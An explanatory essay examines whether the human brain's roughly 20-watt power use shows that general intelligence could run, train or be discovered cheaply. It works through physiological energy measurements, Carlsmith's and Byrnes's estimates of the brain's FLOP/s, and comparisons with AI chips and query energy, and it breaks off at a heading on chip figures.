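# The Human Brain's Twenty Watts as Evidence That General Intelligence Can Be Cheap

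## The argument and the twenty-watt figure

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a bright LED lamp draws. Among machines, artificial intelligence (AI) systems come nearest to its range of abilities, and companies train and run them in data centres that draw megawatts. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) puts the brain at about 17 watts and a large computing cluster at about 2 megawatts, some 120,000 times as much.

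Some writers take this contrast as proof that general intelligence, the ability to learn and do the whole range of mental work that people do, need not require data centres. If they are right, a group with thousands of dollars, or a few million, to spend on computing might one day do what now costs hundreds of millions. Whether that is possible depends largely on why the brain is so efficient. The efficiency may come from the physical material, the neurons and their connections, which a digital chip can't simply copy. Or it may come from a better way of learning from experience, which a programmer who understood it well enough could copy.

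### The premises

Written out, the argument is short:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. People are generally intelligent because of what their brains do.
3. A brain uses about 20 watts.
4. Therefore a physical system can be generally intelligent on about 20 watts.

This is an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by pointing to a case where it has happened. Someone who thinks the mind is partly non-physical will reject the first premise. The second is close to true by definition, since most writers on AI measure generality against human abilities. The third is empirical, and measurements support it well.

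So most readers should accept line 4, but they may take it to cover more than it does. It is about "a physical system", which might have to be made of living cells, and it gives no price for another one and no date by which anyone will build it. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, 20 watts costs about $26 a year, but whoever runs an AI system also has to buy the chips, so a machine that uses little power can still be expensive to own.

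### Units

Watts and joules are easy to mix up. A joule is an amount of energy, about what it takes to lift an apple one metre. A watt is a rate, one joule per second, so a 20-watt lamp uses 72,000 joules if someone leaves it on for an hour. (Electricity bills use watt-hours, and one watt-hour is 3,600 joules.)

Computation, like energy, can be measured as an amount or as a rate. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication, such as a cashier adding one price to a running total. FLOP/s is the number of these per second, so a cashier who adds one price every second works at 1 FLOP/s. Since a watt is one joule per second, dividing a machine's FLOP/s by its watts cancels the seconds and gives FLOP per joule, the amount of computation the machine does with each joule of energy.

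Precision is the number of bits (binary digits) a machine uses for each number. Chips use less energy at lower precision because the arithmetic is simpler, just as adding up prices is easier for a shopper who rounds $3.99 to $4.

Training is the computation that produces a capable system, and running is the computation the system then uses to do its tasks. Similarly, a person may need months of driving lessons before they can make a twenty-minute drive to work.

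### Running, training and discovering

People who cite the brain's 20 watts may mean that general intelligence can be run with few resources, that it can be trained with few resources, or that it can be discovered with few resources.

Several billion brains now run general intelligence on about 20 watts each, which directly supports the claim about running, but only for intelligence that runs on neurons. A program that had to imitate neurons on a digital chip might need far more than 20 watts to do the same work, and line 4 would still be true.

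The twenty-watt figure gives the claim about training some support. A person goes from newborn to working adult in about 20 years, and 20 watts over 20 years comes to about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, or 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh). That is around $500 of electricity at the price above. But the 3.5 MWh does not include the energy that went into the evolution of the newborn's brain. Human childhood therefore shows that learning can be cheap for a system that starts where a baby starts.

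Brains provide almost no evidence for the claim about discovery, which is that somebody could find a working design without spending heavily on experiments. Parents make new brains without knowing how they work. The resources needed to use something are also a poor guide to the resources needed to find it. Someone who knows a lock's combination can open it in seconds, but finding the combination may take days. The brain would draw 20 watts whether a small group could find the right design early or the search would take hundreds of expensive failures.

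### Two recent uses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would very probably kill everyone, use the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *But won't we run out of data* they reply to readers who expect AI to stall for want of data, electricity or money. "We run on 100 watts," they write, and they take this as proof that no fundamental obstacle rules out general intelligence on the power of a large light bulb. (Their 100 watts is the figure for the whole body.)

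That is a fairly modest claim about running an intelligent system. They need it only to show that a shortage of electricity can't be a permanent barrier. They cite other evidence that engineers will move toward the brain's efficiency: leading AI hardware has been getting 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, and by one 2024 estimate the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At 40 percent a year, hardware takes almost seven years to become ten times as efficient, and an engineer can't learn from the brain whether that trend will last. They argue separately that people learn from much less data than AI systems need, so data-efficient minds must be possible too.

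Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has used the comparison between humans and AI to defend AI's energy use. On 20 February 2026, he took questions in New Delhi at an event that *The Indian Express* hosted alongside the India AI Impact Summit. One question was about the energy needed to train large AI models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026). Altman objected that critics compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer a single question. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, as quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (2026). He counted 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time, and added the evolution of the hundred billion people who came before. He argued that the fair comparison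 is between the energy a trained model and a trained person each use to answer a question, and that by this measure "probably, AI has already caught up".

Altman was defending his industry's electricity use, not arguing that intelligence can run on little energy. His remark about food weakens the looser versions of the twenty-watt argument, because 20 watts is the power used by a brain that has already had two decades of training.

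A human body running at 100 watts uses 17.5 MWh in twenty years. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of what AI hardware might still borrow from biology, puts the energy for training a large language model at millions or billions of watt-hours. It estimates that 25 years of a human life take as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is a small model by current standards. Training a model on a billion watt-hours would take as much energy as about 46 such lives. But one trained model can answer millions of people, while every person has to grow up separately, so Altman has a point if energy is counted per answer.

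Altman's appeal to evolution is weaker. Mark Tyson objected in Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons 'unfair' bleats Sam Altman* (2026) that computers came from human minds, so AI depends on evolution too. If so, the energy evolution used should be counted for both humans and AI.

### Where the figure comes from

Physiologists can't measure a living brain's power use directly, so they estimate it from the oxygen the brain consumes. The brain burns glucose with oxygen, both supplied by the blood, and keeps almost no reserve of energy. The amount of oxygen removed from the blood as it passes through the brain is therefore a good guide to the energy released there.

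The calculation needs two measurements. Schurr (2025), in *Where Is the Oxygen?*, traces the original methods to the physiologist Seymour Kety. The first measurement is blood flow. A volunteer breathes nitrous oxide, which dissolves in brain tissue without taking part in its chemistry, so that the speed at which the gas builds up there depends on how much blood is coming through. The second is the difference in oxygen content between blood from an artery and blood from a vein that drains the brain. Multiplying them gives the rate of use:

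*oxygen used per minute = blood flow per minute × (arterial oxygen − venous oxygen)*

With a textbook blood flow of about 50 millilitres (mL) per 100 grams of brain per minute, and with each 100 mL of blood giving up about 7 mL of oxygen, the product is 3.5 mL of oxygen per 100 grams per minute. That is Kety's average, and it is also the one in BioNumbers' *Average rate of oxygen consumption of the brain*, an entry in a database of biological quantities, which takes it from the neuroscientist Louis Sokoloff. The rest is arithmetic. Burning sugar releases about 20.9 joules for each mL of oxygen (another textbook value), so for a brain of 1,400 grams:

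- 3.5 mL per 100 g per minute × 1,400 g = 49 mL of oxygen per minute
- 49 mL × 20.9 joules per mL = 1,024 joules per minute
- 1,024 joules ÷ 60 seconds = 17 watts

The oxygen method gives 17 watts, the figure Jamadar and colleagues use, so "20 watts" is a round number on the high side. Other methods give slightly higher figures. *Metabolic compartmentalization between astroglia and neurons* puts the brain's glucose use at 31 micromoles per 100 grams per minute, which would yield about 20 watts if the brain burned all of it completely. Complete burning takes six molecules of oxygen per molecule of glucose, but Kety calculated a ratio of 5.54 from measurements in people, so incomplete burning accounts for part of the difference between the two estimates. Blazey, Snyder and colleagues (2018) gathered 47 studies to try to determine that ratio more precisely in *A systematic meta-analysis of oxygen-to-glucose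 and oxygen-to-carbohydrate ratios*.

Another rough estimate, in Hypertextbook's *Power of a Human Brain*, starts from diet. Eating 2,400 kilocalories a day supplies an average of 116 watts, and the brain uses a fifth of that, or about 23 watts. This is probably too high, because a fifth is the brain's share of the energy the body uses at rest, while the 2,400 kilocalories also fuel activity such as walking.

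Whether the brain uses 17 watts or 23 doesn't affect the argument, because a data centre uses vastly more power than either.

### Hard thinking adds about a watt

The figure barely rises when a person sits an exam. Jamadar and colleagues report that goal-directed thinking raises the brain's glucose use by about 5 percent over rest, and 5 percent of 17 watts is less than one watt. *The Central Governor Model of Exercise Regulation Teaches Us Precious Little* cites an estimate that an effortful task uses at most 0.2 extra calories. If those are food calories, the resting brain uses that much in about 50 seconds.

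Energy use varies more in single regions than in the brain as a whole. *Stimulated changes in localized cerebral energy consumption under anesthesia* (Shulman, Rothman and Hyder, 1999) reports that sensory stimulation raises local glucose use by 10 to 40 percent in awake people. *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism* gives a range from half the waking rate in deep sleep to almost 50 percent above it under stimulation. These changes add up to little because the busy regions are only part of the brain, and because another set of regions, most active at rest, becomes less active during a task.

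*An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* describes a continuing debate over whether mental effort uses extra energy. Doubters note that blood sugar stays level during mental work. Others cite animal studies in which a task drains glucose from particular brain regions, and human scans that show local rises in energy use. Both sets of observations make sense if mental effort uses slightly more energy in particular regions.

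Schurr's concern is that functional MRI, the usual scanning method, may misjudge what happens when a brain region becomes active, because it measures changes in the blood and misses oxygen already in the tissue. That could well change the estimates for short bursts of activity. It should matter much less for the resting average, since a brain relying on stored oxygen would soon run out.

A brain that can think uses 17 to 20 watts whether or not it is thinking hard, so the power needed for thought is the whole amount, rather than one watt with the other 16 as overhead. In the theoretical work that Jamadar and colleagues review, constant background activity helps the brain respond quickly, and a much quieter brain would be slow to start on a task. Some of the baseline power also goes into consolidating memories, and some keeps cells alive.

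### Brain, body or food supply

Yudkowsky and Soares count the power used by the whole body, which is five times the brain-only figure that most other writers use. The table's calculation of energy over 20 years assumes adult power throughout, which overstates how much a small child's body uses.

| What one counts | Power | Energy over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 17–20 W | 3.0–3.5 MWh |
| Body at rest | 60–80 W | 10.5–14 MWh |
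| Body, with activity | about 100 W | 17.5 MWh |

The two figures for the body come from an endnote to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, which starts from a resting rate of about one watt per kilogram. The oxygen method gives a similar result. *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy use, reports that a resting 70-kilogram adult uses about 250 mL of oxygen a minute, or 87 watts by the conversion above.

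It is reasonable to count only the brain's power, because legs and intestines do no thinking and a machine that plugs into the wall needs neither. The argument for counting the whole body's power is that a brain dies within minutes without a heart and lungs, just as a chip is useless without a power supply and cooling. The body is the safer choice for an existence proof, because the only generally intelligent systems anyone has observed had one. Yudkowsky and Soares use the body's figure, which is five times the brain's, and their conclusion still holds by a wide margin.

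The case for counting the whole body's energy is stronger for learning. Olin-Ammentorp uses 20 watts to estimate the energy needed for speech but 100 watts for learning, because the whole body may help gather the information a person learns from. A baby, for example, learns about objects by grabbing them. The brain's share of the body's energy also changes with age. Jamadar and colleagues note that the brain takes up to half of the body's resting energy in early childhood, compared with a fifth in adults.

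One can also count the energy that farms, lorries and kitchens use to deliver a meal. If they used five joules for every joule eaten, a 100-watt person would require 600 watts in total. This is reasonable as long as the machine's total also includes losses at the power station and the energy used to make the chips. Most unfair comparisons in this area come from including different stages of energy use for the person and the machine.

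Whether one counts the brain alone or the whole body can change how a person's energy use compares with ChatGPT's. Altman has put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, or 1,224 joules. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, compares this with Google's estimate of 0.24 watt-hours for a median prompt to its Gemini model and the research group Epoch AI's estimate of about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical query to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. A 20-watt brain uses 1,224 joules in 61 seconds, and a 100-watt body uses the same amount in 12. A person who takes half a minute to answer a question therefore uses less energy than the average ChatGPT query if one counts only the brain, but more if one counts the whole body.

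Olin-Ammentorp reaches a similar conclusion from the speed of speech. People talk at about 200 words a minute, which at 20 watts is 6 joules per word. He finds that language models on widely used AI chips use less energy per word, provided each chip handles many requests at once. Altman is therefore probably right about short text answers. But his figure of 0.34 watt-hours is an average over ordinary chat, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Altman published it before OpenAI released GPT-5 and that harder requests use more. A job that runs a model for hours would need its own measurement.

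## How many operations per second the brain performs

To compare a brain with a chip, we need to know how much computing the brain does with its 20 watts. Researchers can try to estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do the same work. No instrument can measure the brain's computing directly, because neurons don't add and multiply digits the way a chip does.

The most thorough estimate is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts, and he warns that the experts in his sample may have leaned toward low estimates.

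Some of his numbers have more than twenty digits, so he uses a shorthand in which 1e15 is a 1 followed by 15 zeros. For comparison, Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, could do up to 1e14 FLOP/s.

### An estimate of what is enough

In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith explains the aim with a bridge analogy. A builder wants to cross a river and has a pile of bricks, but the only existing bridge is steel. The builder can try to work out how many bricks it would take to do the steel's job. If the answer is 100,000, then that many are enough, though a better design might need far fewer.

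Carlsmith's figures are the same kind of estimate. If 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, then some program running at that speed could do any mental task a person can do, such as writing software or reviewing a scientific paper. This doesn't mean that the brain performs 1e15 operations a second, just as the steel bridge doesn't contain 100,000 bricks. Evolution had to fit the brain inside a skull and improve it bit by bit without starting over, so an engineer might find a program that needs fewer operations.

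One working program would prove that 1e15 operations per second is enough, but to prove that it is necessary, someone would have to rule out every program that uses fewer. All the figures also assume a computer with enough memory, and fast enough access to it, to keep its processors busy.

### Counting spikes

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which is to estimate the computation needed to model the brain's signalling.

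A neuron signals by firing spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along a fibre called the axon. The axon's branches end at synapses, which are junctions with other neurons. A spike that reaches a synapse can release chemicals that push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down a little. If the combined pushes raise the voltage enough, the receiving neuron fires its own spike. The many other processes inside a neuron can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the neuron sends, so a model that got the signals right could leave those processes out.

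The simplest version of the estimate multiplies three numbers:

*FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike through a synapse*

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Average spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 1e13 | 1e15 |
| FLOP per spike through a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 1e13 | 1e17 |

The high estimate of the brain's operations per second is 10,000 times the low one. The synapse count and the firing rate each contribute a factor of 10, and the number of operations counted per spike contributes a factor of 100.

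The synapse count comes from multiplying about 100 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The count is uncertain because anatomists can see synapses only with an electron microscope, and synapses start to decay soon after death.

The brain's power supply limits how often its neurons can fire on average. A neuron can fire more than 100 spikes a second, and many older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed an average around that level. Carlsmith relies on the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that at 13 the brain would use more than the whole body does. Lennie estimated the average in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 0.16 spikes per second. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, but they may be biased toward the busiest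 cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

A spike's effect at a synapse could be as simple as one addition. Each synapse has a strength, or weight, and the spike adds this weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The addition needn't be very precise. A 2015 study found at least 4.7 bits of information per synapse, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would do. But real synapses sometimes fail to release their chemicals, apparently at random, and the effect of a spike rises and fades over several milliseconds. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer, allows 40 FLOP for the rise and fall alone. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 FLOP covers that and leaves room for things he may have missed.

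A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so one might expect this to be cheap. But a program can ignore a synapse until a spike arrives, which happens about once a second or less, while most models of firing update every neuron every millisecond or so, whether or not anything has happened. The cost depends heavily on the model:

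| Model of firing | Cost per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Rule from artificial neural networks: pass on a positive total, otherwise zero | 1 FLOP per 10 milliseconds | 1e13 |
| Eugene Izhikevich's simplified neuron | 13 FLOP per millisecond | about 1e15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track the neuron's electrical currents | 120 FLOP per 0.1 milliseconds | about 1e17 |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley equations are probably more detailed than necessary. He uses 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for firing, the same range as for synapses.

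Carlsmith allows the same number of operations again for learning, the changes that experience makes to synapses and neurons. Some of these changes are slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of the tiny spines on which many synapses sit appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Artificial networks usually learn by adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, which takes about as much computation as running the network. Neither fact shows how the brain learns, and neuroscientists have no agreed model of it. Carlsmith counts learning among his largest uncertainties. His figure for it has some of the weakest evidence in the estimate, though it matters most to anyone who hopes to copy the brain's learning algorithm.

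Adding three ranges of the same size at most triples the estimate. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty, so the estimate stays at roughly 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

### Scaling up from vision

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measure how much computation the computer uses, and scale that up to the whole brain. Carlsmith calls this the functional method.

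The retina, the layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye, is a good candidate for estimating computation because researchers can control the light that goes in and record the spikes that come out. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 1e9 calculations per second would match it, assuming that its job is to detect edges and motion. But the retina also anticipates where a moving object is going and adapts to different lighting. Carlsmith estimates that neural networks that predict the retina's spikes need far more computation, about 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, though he is very unsure of those numbers.

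The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times the retina, depending on whether one scales by mass, energy use, neurons or synapses. Moravec's figure for the retina therefore implies 1e12 to 1e15 operations per second for the brain, and the neural-network figures imply 1e16 to 1e20. These estimates span a factor of 100 million, so this method does little to narrow the range obtained by counting spikes.

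For the visual cortex, which processes signals from the retina, Carlsmith starts with EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts pictures into categories using about 1e9 FLOP per picture. His middle estimate goes like this:

- People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the program would need 1e10 FLOP/s to keep up.
- Suppose that full human accuracy takes 100 times as much, or 1e12 FLOP/s.
- The visual cortex has 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. Suppose that it uses 1 percent of its capacity for this kind of task, which is 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain's.
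- Dividing 1e12 by those shares gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Carlsmith calls the two numbers he assumed "very made-up". Other assumptions give estimates from 1e13 to 3e17 operations per second. Since even the higher estimates don't go far beyond 1e17, he takes the result as weak evidence that his spike-counting range isn't much too low.

### Landauer's principle

The brain's 20 watts also put a physical limit on some kinds of computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. Before erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is certain to be, say, 0. The disorder that has left the bit has to go somewhere, so it goes into the surroundings as heat. The minimum depends only on temperature:

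*energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2*

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which is 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin (the minus sign means a decimal point followed by 22 zeros before the first digit). *T* is the temperature in kelvin, about 310 for a human body, and ln 2 is about 0.69. So:

- 1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.69 = about 3e-21 joules per bit
- 20 joules per second ÷ 3e-21 joules per bit = about 7e21 bits per second

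Ordinary arithmetic erases bits. After a chip adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the 7, nobody can tell whether it started with 3 and 4 or with 2 and 5. If each FLOP erased one bit, a computer that used only the minimum energy needed for erasure could do 7e21 FLOP/s on 20 watts. Carlsmith puts the limit at about 1e21 FLOP/s for 8-bit arithmetic and about 1e19 for the multiplier circuits engineers use now.

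This doesn't quite settle how much computation a machine could need to match the brain. The brain may not use anything like ordinary arithmetic. In theory, a machine can also do complicated computations while erasing very few bits, as long as it keeps enough intermediate results. If the brain worked like that, an ordinary computer might need more than 1e21 FLOP/s to match it.

Several experts Carlsmith consulted were nonetheless confident that the real requirement is far below the limit. One reason is that neurons spend a lot of energy on things that erase no bits. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in his 2023 piece on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. A neuron uses energy along the whole length of its axon to send a spike, but the axon only moves a bit from one place to another.

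### Communication

Carlsmith also briefly covers a method based on how fast information moves around the brain. Processors sit idle while they wait for data, so a well-designed computer has processing and communication in sensible proportion. If the brain does too, the speed of its communication gives some indication of how much it computes.

The research group AI Impacts estimated the brain's computing speed using a standard computer test of how quickly a machine can follow links through a large network. If each spike through a synapse counts as one link followed, the brain follows between 2e13 and 6e14 links per second. Across eight top supercomputers, the ratio of FLOP/s to links followed per second was fairly steady, at 500 to 600. At that ratio, the brain would perform about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

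Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, compared the brain more loosely with a V100 chip. He estimated that the brain's communication was no better than the chip's, which would suggest that the brain performs 1e14 FLOP/s or less. The two estimates made this way differ by at least a factor of 100, and Carlsmith checked neither.

### Carlsmith's conclusions

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 1e21 at under 10 percent. These probabilities are his own judgments, and he stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

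On paper, ten V100s provided 1e15 FLOP/s in 2020 for about $100,000. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), which tries to estimate how much machine thinking the world's energy could support, puts one of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin accelerators at about 5e16 FLOP/s, although this is a peak rate at 4-bit precision. If Carlsmith's middle figure is right, a group with a modest budget has been able to buy enough raw processing power for years. It could not buy the software, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create, or the much larger computation that training would take.

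### The case for a lower number

Byrnes thinks Carlsmith was too cautious. He gives a 75 percent chance that a single gaming PC from early 2023 could run an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, once researchers had known how to build one for about three years. The graphics card he has in mind, Nvidia's RTX 4090, does 8.3e13 FLOP/s, so he is defending a figure of about 1e14.

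Byrnes starts by lowering the inputs to Carlsmith's multiplication. He thinks 1e14 synapses is a much better guess than 1e15, because the higher count seems to assume that every neuron has as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex, and most don't. He also prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1. Both changes have some support in Carlsmith's report, which cites an AI Impacts estimate of 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses and Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes per second for the cortex. Allowing some margin for error, Byrnes estimates 1e13 to 1e14 spikes through synapses per second.

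He counts each spike as 1 FLOP. He cites a paper on what dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, might contribute to the brain's algorithm, and he interprets that contribution as some simple ANDs and ORs. An AND needs much less circuitry than a floating-point addition, so on that view even 1 FLOP is generous, though he suspects that dendrites do other things as well.

Byrnes thinks that modelling neurons one by one is like multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor. The laptop could multiply them directly in a few processor steps, while the simulation does vastly more work to get the same answer. Similarly, a programmer who understood what the neurons were computing could program that directly, which he guesses would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 100.

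In December 2025 he added a real example, from a 2011 article about the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990. The console's processor ran at about 3 megahertz. An emulator that tried to reproduce the console perfectly could barely run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. Yet emulators that were good enough to play the games had run well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. They relied on special fixes for particular games and did not always draw every pixel correctly.

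The analogy shows that simulating a device can take far more computation than doing its job. It doesn't show that the saving for a brain is a factor of 100, a number Byrnes says he is stating without justification. The saving also requires knowing what the device is for. The programmers who wrote the quick emulators knew what a game should look like, but neuroscientists don't know what task most of the brain's circuits perform. Until they do, copying the brain may require something closer to the full simulation.

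Another gap in Byrnes's sum is that it counts only what happens at synapses. If a program has to update every neuron each millisecond, even Izhikevich's simplified neuron takes about 1e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain, ten times Byrnes's total of 1e14. Byrnes could reply that his factor of 100 covers this, or that a good program would update neurons less often. Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a program could let a neuron's inputs build up for a while and then work out all its spikes at once. Either reply might be right, but Byrnes's total would then depend on shortcuts that nobody has shown to work for a brain.

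Byrnes says that if he is wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with brute-force computation.

### The case for a higher number

The estimates rise steeply as a model includes more detail. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain at several levels. They got 1e15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons, 1e18 for a network of individual spiking neurons and 1e43 for the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most people thought the necessary detail lay between the spiking network and a model of the cell's chemistry, which would take 1e25. They were interested in copying whole brains, which may need more detail than doing the same tasks, but not everyone uses 1e15 as the default estimate.

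Dendrites are probably the most important of these details. In the simplest models, they only carry inputs to the cell body, which adds them up. Real dendrites can produce their own spikes, and in one set of measurements in living animals they did so five to ten times as often as the cell body. As a result, inputs close together can have a larger effect than the same inputs spread over the cell. When Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues modelled a neuron from the hippocampus in 2003, a simple one-layer network explained 82 percent of the variation in its firing, while a network with a second layer representing the dendrites explained 94 percent.

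Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith's project and now runs the AI company Anthropic, argued that the extra computation is small because dendrites are tree-shaped. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and turning the sum into an output takes another 10, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each branch uses 100 FLOP to add its inputs and 10 to transform the result, and the cell body uses 20 to combine the ten results. The total is then 1,120 FLOP, or 11 percent more. Each input can join only one branch, which limits how much the total can grow.

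But this argument assumes a program that processes all 1,000 inputs at every step. Carlsmith's main estimate requires far fewer operations because it counts a synapse only when a spike arrives. If each of a neuron's 1,000 inputs spikes once per second, the neuron receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes 1 FLOP to process. If the program also has to update 100 dendritic branches in that millisecond, at 10 FLOP each, the computation increases about a thousandfold. Carlsmith points this out himself, but he thinks that most models need fewer branches and that a program might not have to update them so often.

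The best evidence for a very high number in his report is a 2020 study by David Beniaguev and colleagues. They trained artificial neural networks to predict the behaviour of a single neuron from the cortex, using a detailed computer model of the cell in place of a living one. Small networks failed. The one that worked had seven layers with 128 channels in each, and Carlsmith estimates its cost as follows:

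- about 10 million multiplications, each with an addition, per millisecond of the neuron's activity
- 2 FLOP for each pair, or 2e10 FLOP/s for one neuron
- 2e10 × 1e11 neurons = 2e21 FLOP/s for the brain

This is 20,000 times the top of his own range. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which make the neuron's response to its inputs more complicated. When the researchers removed their effects from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

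There are good reasons to think 2e21 is too high. The researchers called their network's complexity an upper bound and expected that someone might find a smaller one. They also required their network to predict voltages and individual spikes to the millisecond, and the brain may not depend on such precision. Carlsmith adds that needing a lot of computing to predict a system doesn't mean the system can do that much computing itself. For example, we can't use a hurricane as a supercomputer just because predicting it takes one.

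Landauer's principle also implies that neurons can't be doing that network's arithmetic the way a chip would. If every 8-bit operation erases 8 bits, then 2e21 of them per second would take at least 48 watts, more than twice what the brain uses. Either a much simpler description of a neuron exists, or the cell's physics produces, with very little energy, a response that a digital chip needs many operations to compute. In the second case, much of the brain's efficiency would come from its physical substrate, and better software would not bring it to ordinary chips.

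Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a test that could help decide whether a single neuron has the abilities of a seven-layer network. If it does, it should be possible to teach a neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a neuron could do this.

Ordinary spikes and synapses are only part of the brain's signaling. Neurons also release neuropeptides, molecules that drift between cells and change how whole groups of neurons behave. Glia, cells about as numerous as neurons, respond to signals and seem to influence some of them. Carlsmith agrees that these mechanisms matter, but he doubts that they add much to the computation needed to model the brain. Neuropeptides are slow and imprecise, and it may take several hundred spikes to release one packet of them. A typical glial cell uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron, which would be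 odd if glia did most of the brain's computing.

Carlsmith's case is weaker for electrical synapses, where current flows directly from one neuron to another. They are fast, so a program might have to update them every millisecond, compared with about once a second for an ordinary synapse. They would then account for most of the operations unless they were about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses. He leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to regard them as minor.

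Attempts to simulate the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* give good reason to distrust all of these numbers somewhat. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers didn't know enough about what the neurons do, which seems to have been a bigger obstacle than a lack of computing power. They know even less about the human brain.

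### What a 2026 paper uses

Sharma expresses the world's computing capacity in "brain-equivalents", so he needs a figure for the brain. He adopts 1e16 FLOP/s, with a range from 1e15 to 1e17, and says that his results are accurate only to within a factor of ten. He takes the range from a 2021 paper by William Levy and Victoria Calvert and from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 work, and he adds no new evidence about neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom's work is odd support for an upper limit of 1e17, since most of their estimates are far higher.

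Sharma also explains the range differently, saying that counting spikes through synapses produces the low end and that including dendrites, glia and slow chemical signals raises the estimate by orders of magnitude. Carlsmith, however, reaches 1e17 without glia or slow chemical signals, which he thinks add little. Sharma misreports the 2015 study's 4.7 bits per synapse as 4.7 distinguishable states, when 4.7 bits means about 26 states. This error doesn't affect his 1e16 estimate.

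Carlsmith lists about ten estimates of the brain's operations per second, published between 1989 and 2017, that range from 1e12 to 1e17. Nearly all of them multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate, and they differ mainly in the values they use for each. Agreement between papers on a figure like 1e15 or 1e16 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because an error in the shared method would make them all wrong.

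The choice of estimate greatly affects any comparison with chips. If the brain performs 1e16 operations per second on 20 watts, as Sharma estimates, it is 100 times as efficient as it would be at Byrnes's estimate of 1e14.

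## Operations per joule in brains and in chips

Sharma estimates that the brain performs 1e16 operations per second, and Byrnes estimates 1e14. At 20 watts, that is 5e14 operations per joule on Sharma's estimate and 5e12 on Byrnes's. Nvidia's newest data-centre chip, Rubin, performs about 1.4e13 operations per joule at its lowest precision. The brain is therefore about 36 times as efficient as the chip on Sharma's estimate, but the chip is almost three times as efficient as the brain on Byrnes's.

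The brain's FLOP/s figures describe a computer that could do the brain's work. Dividing them by 20 watts gives the FLOP per joule that computer would need to run on the same power.

### Chip figures

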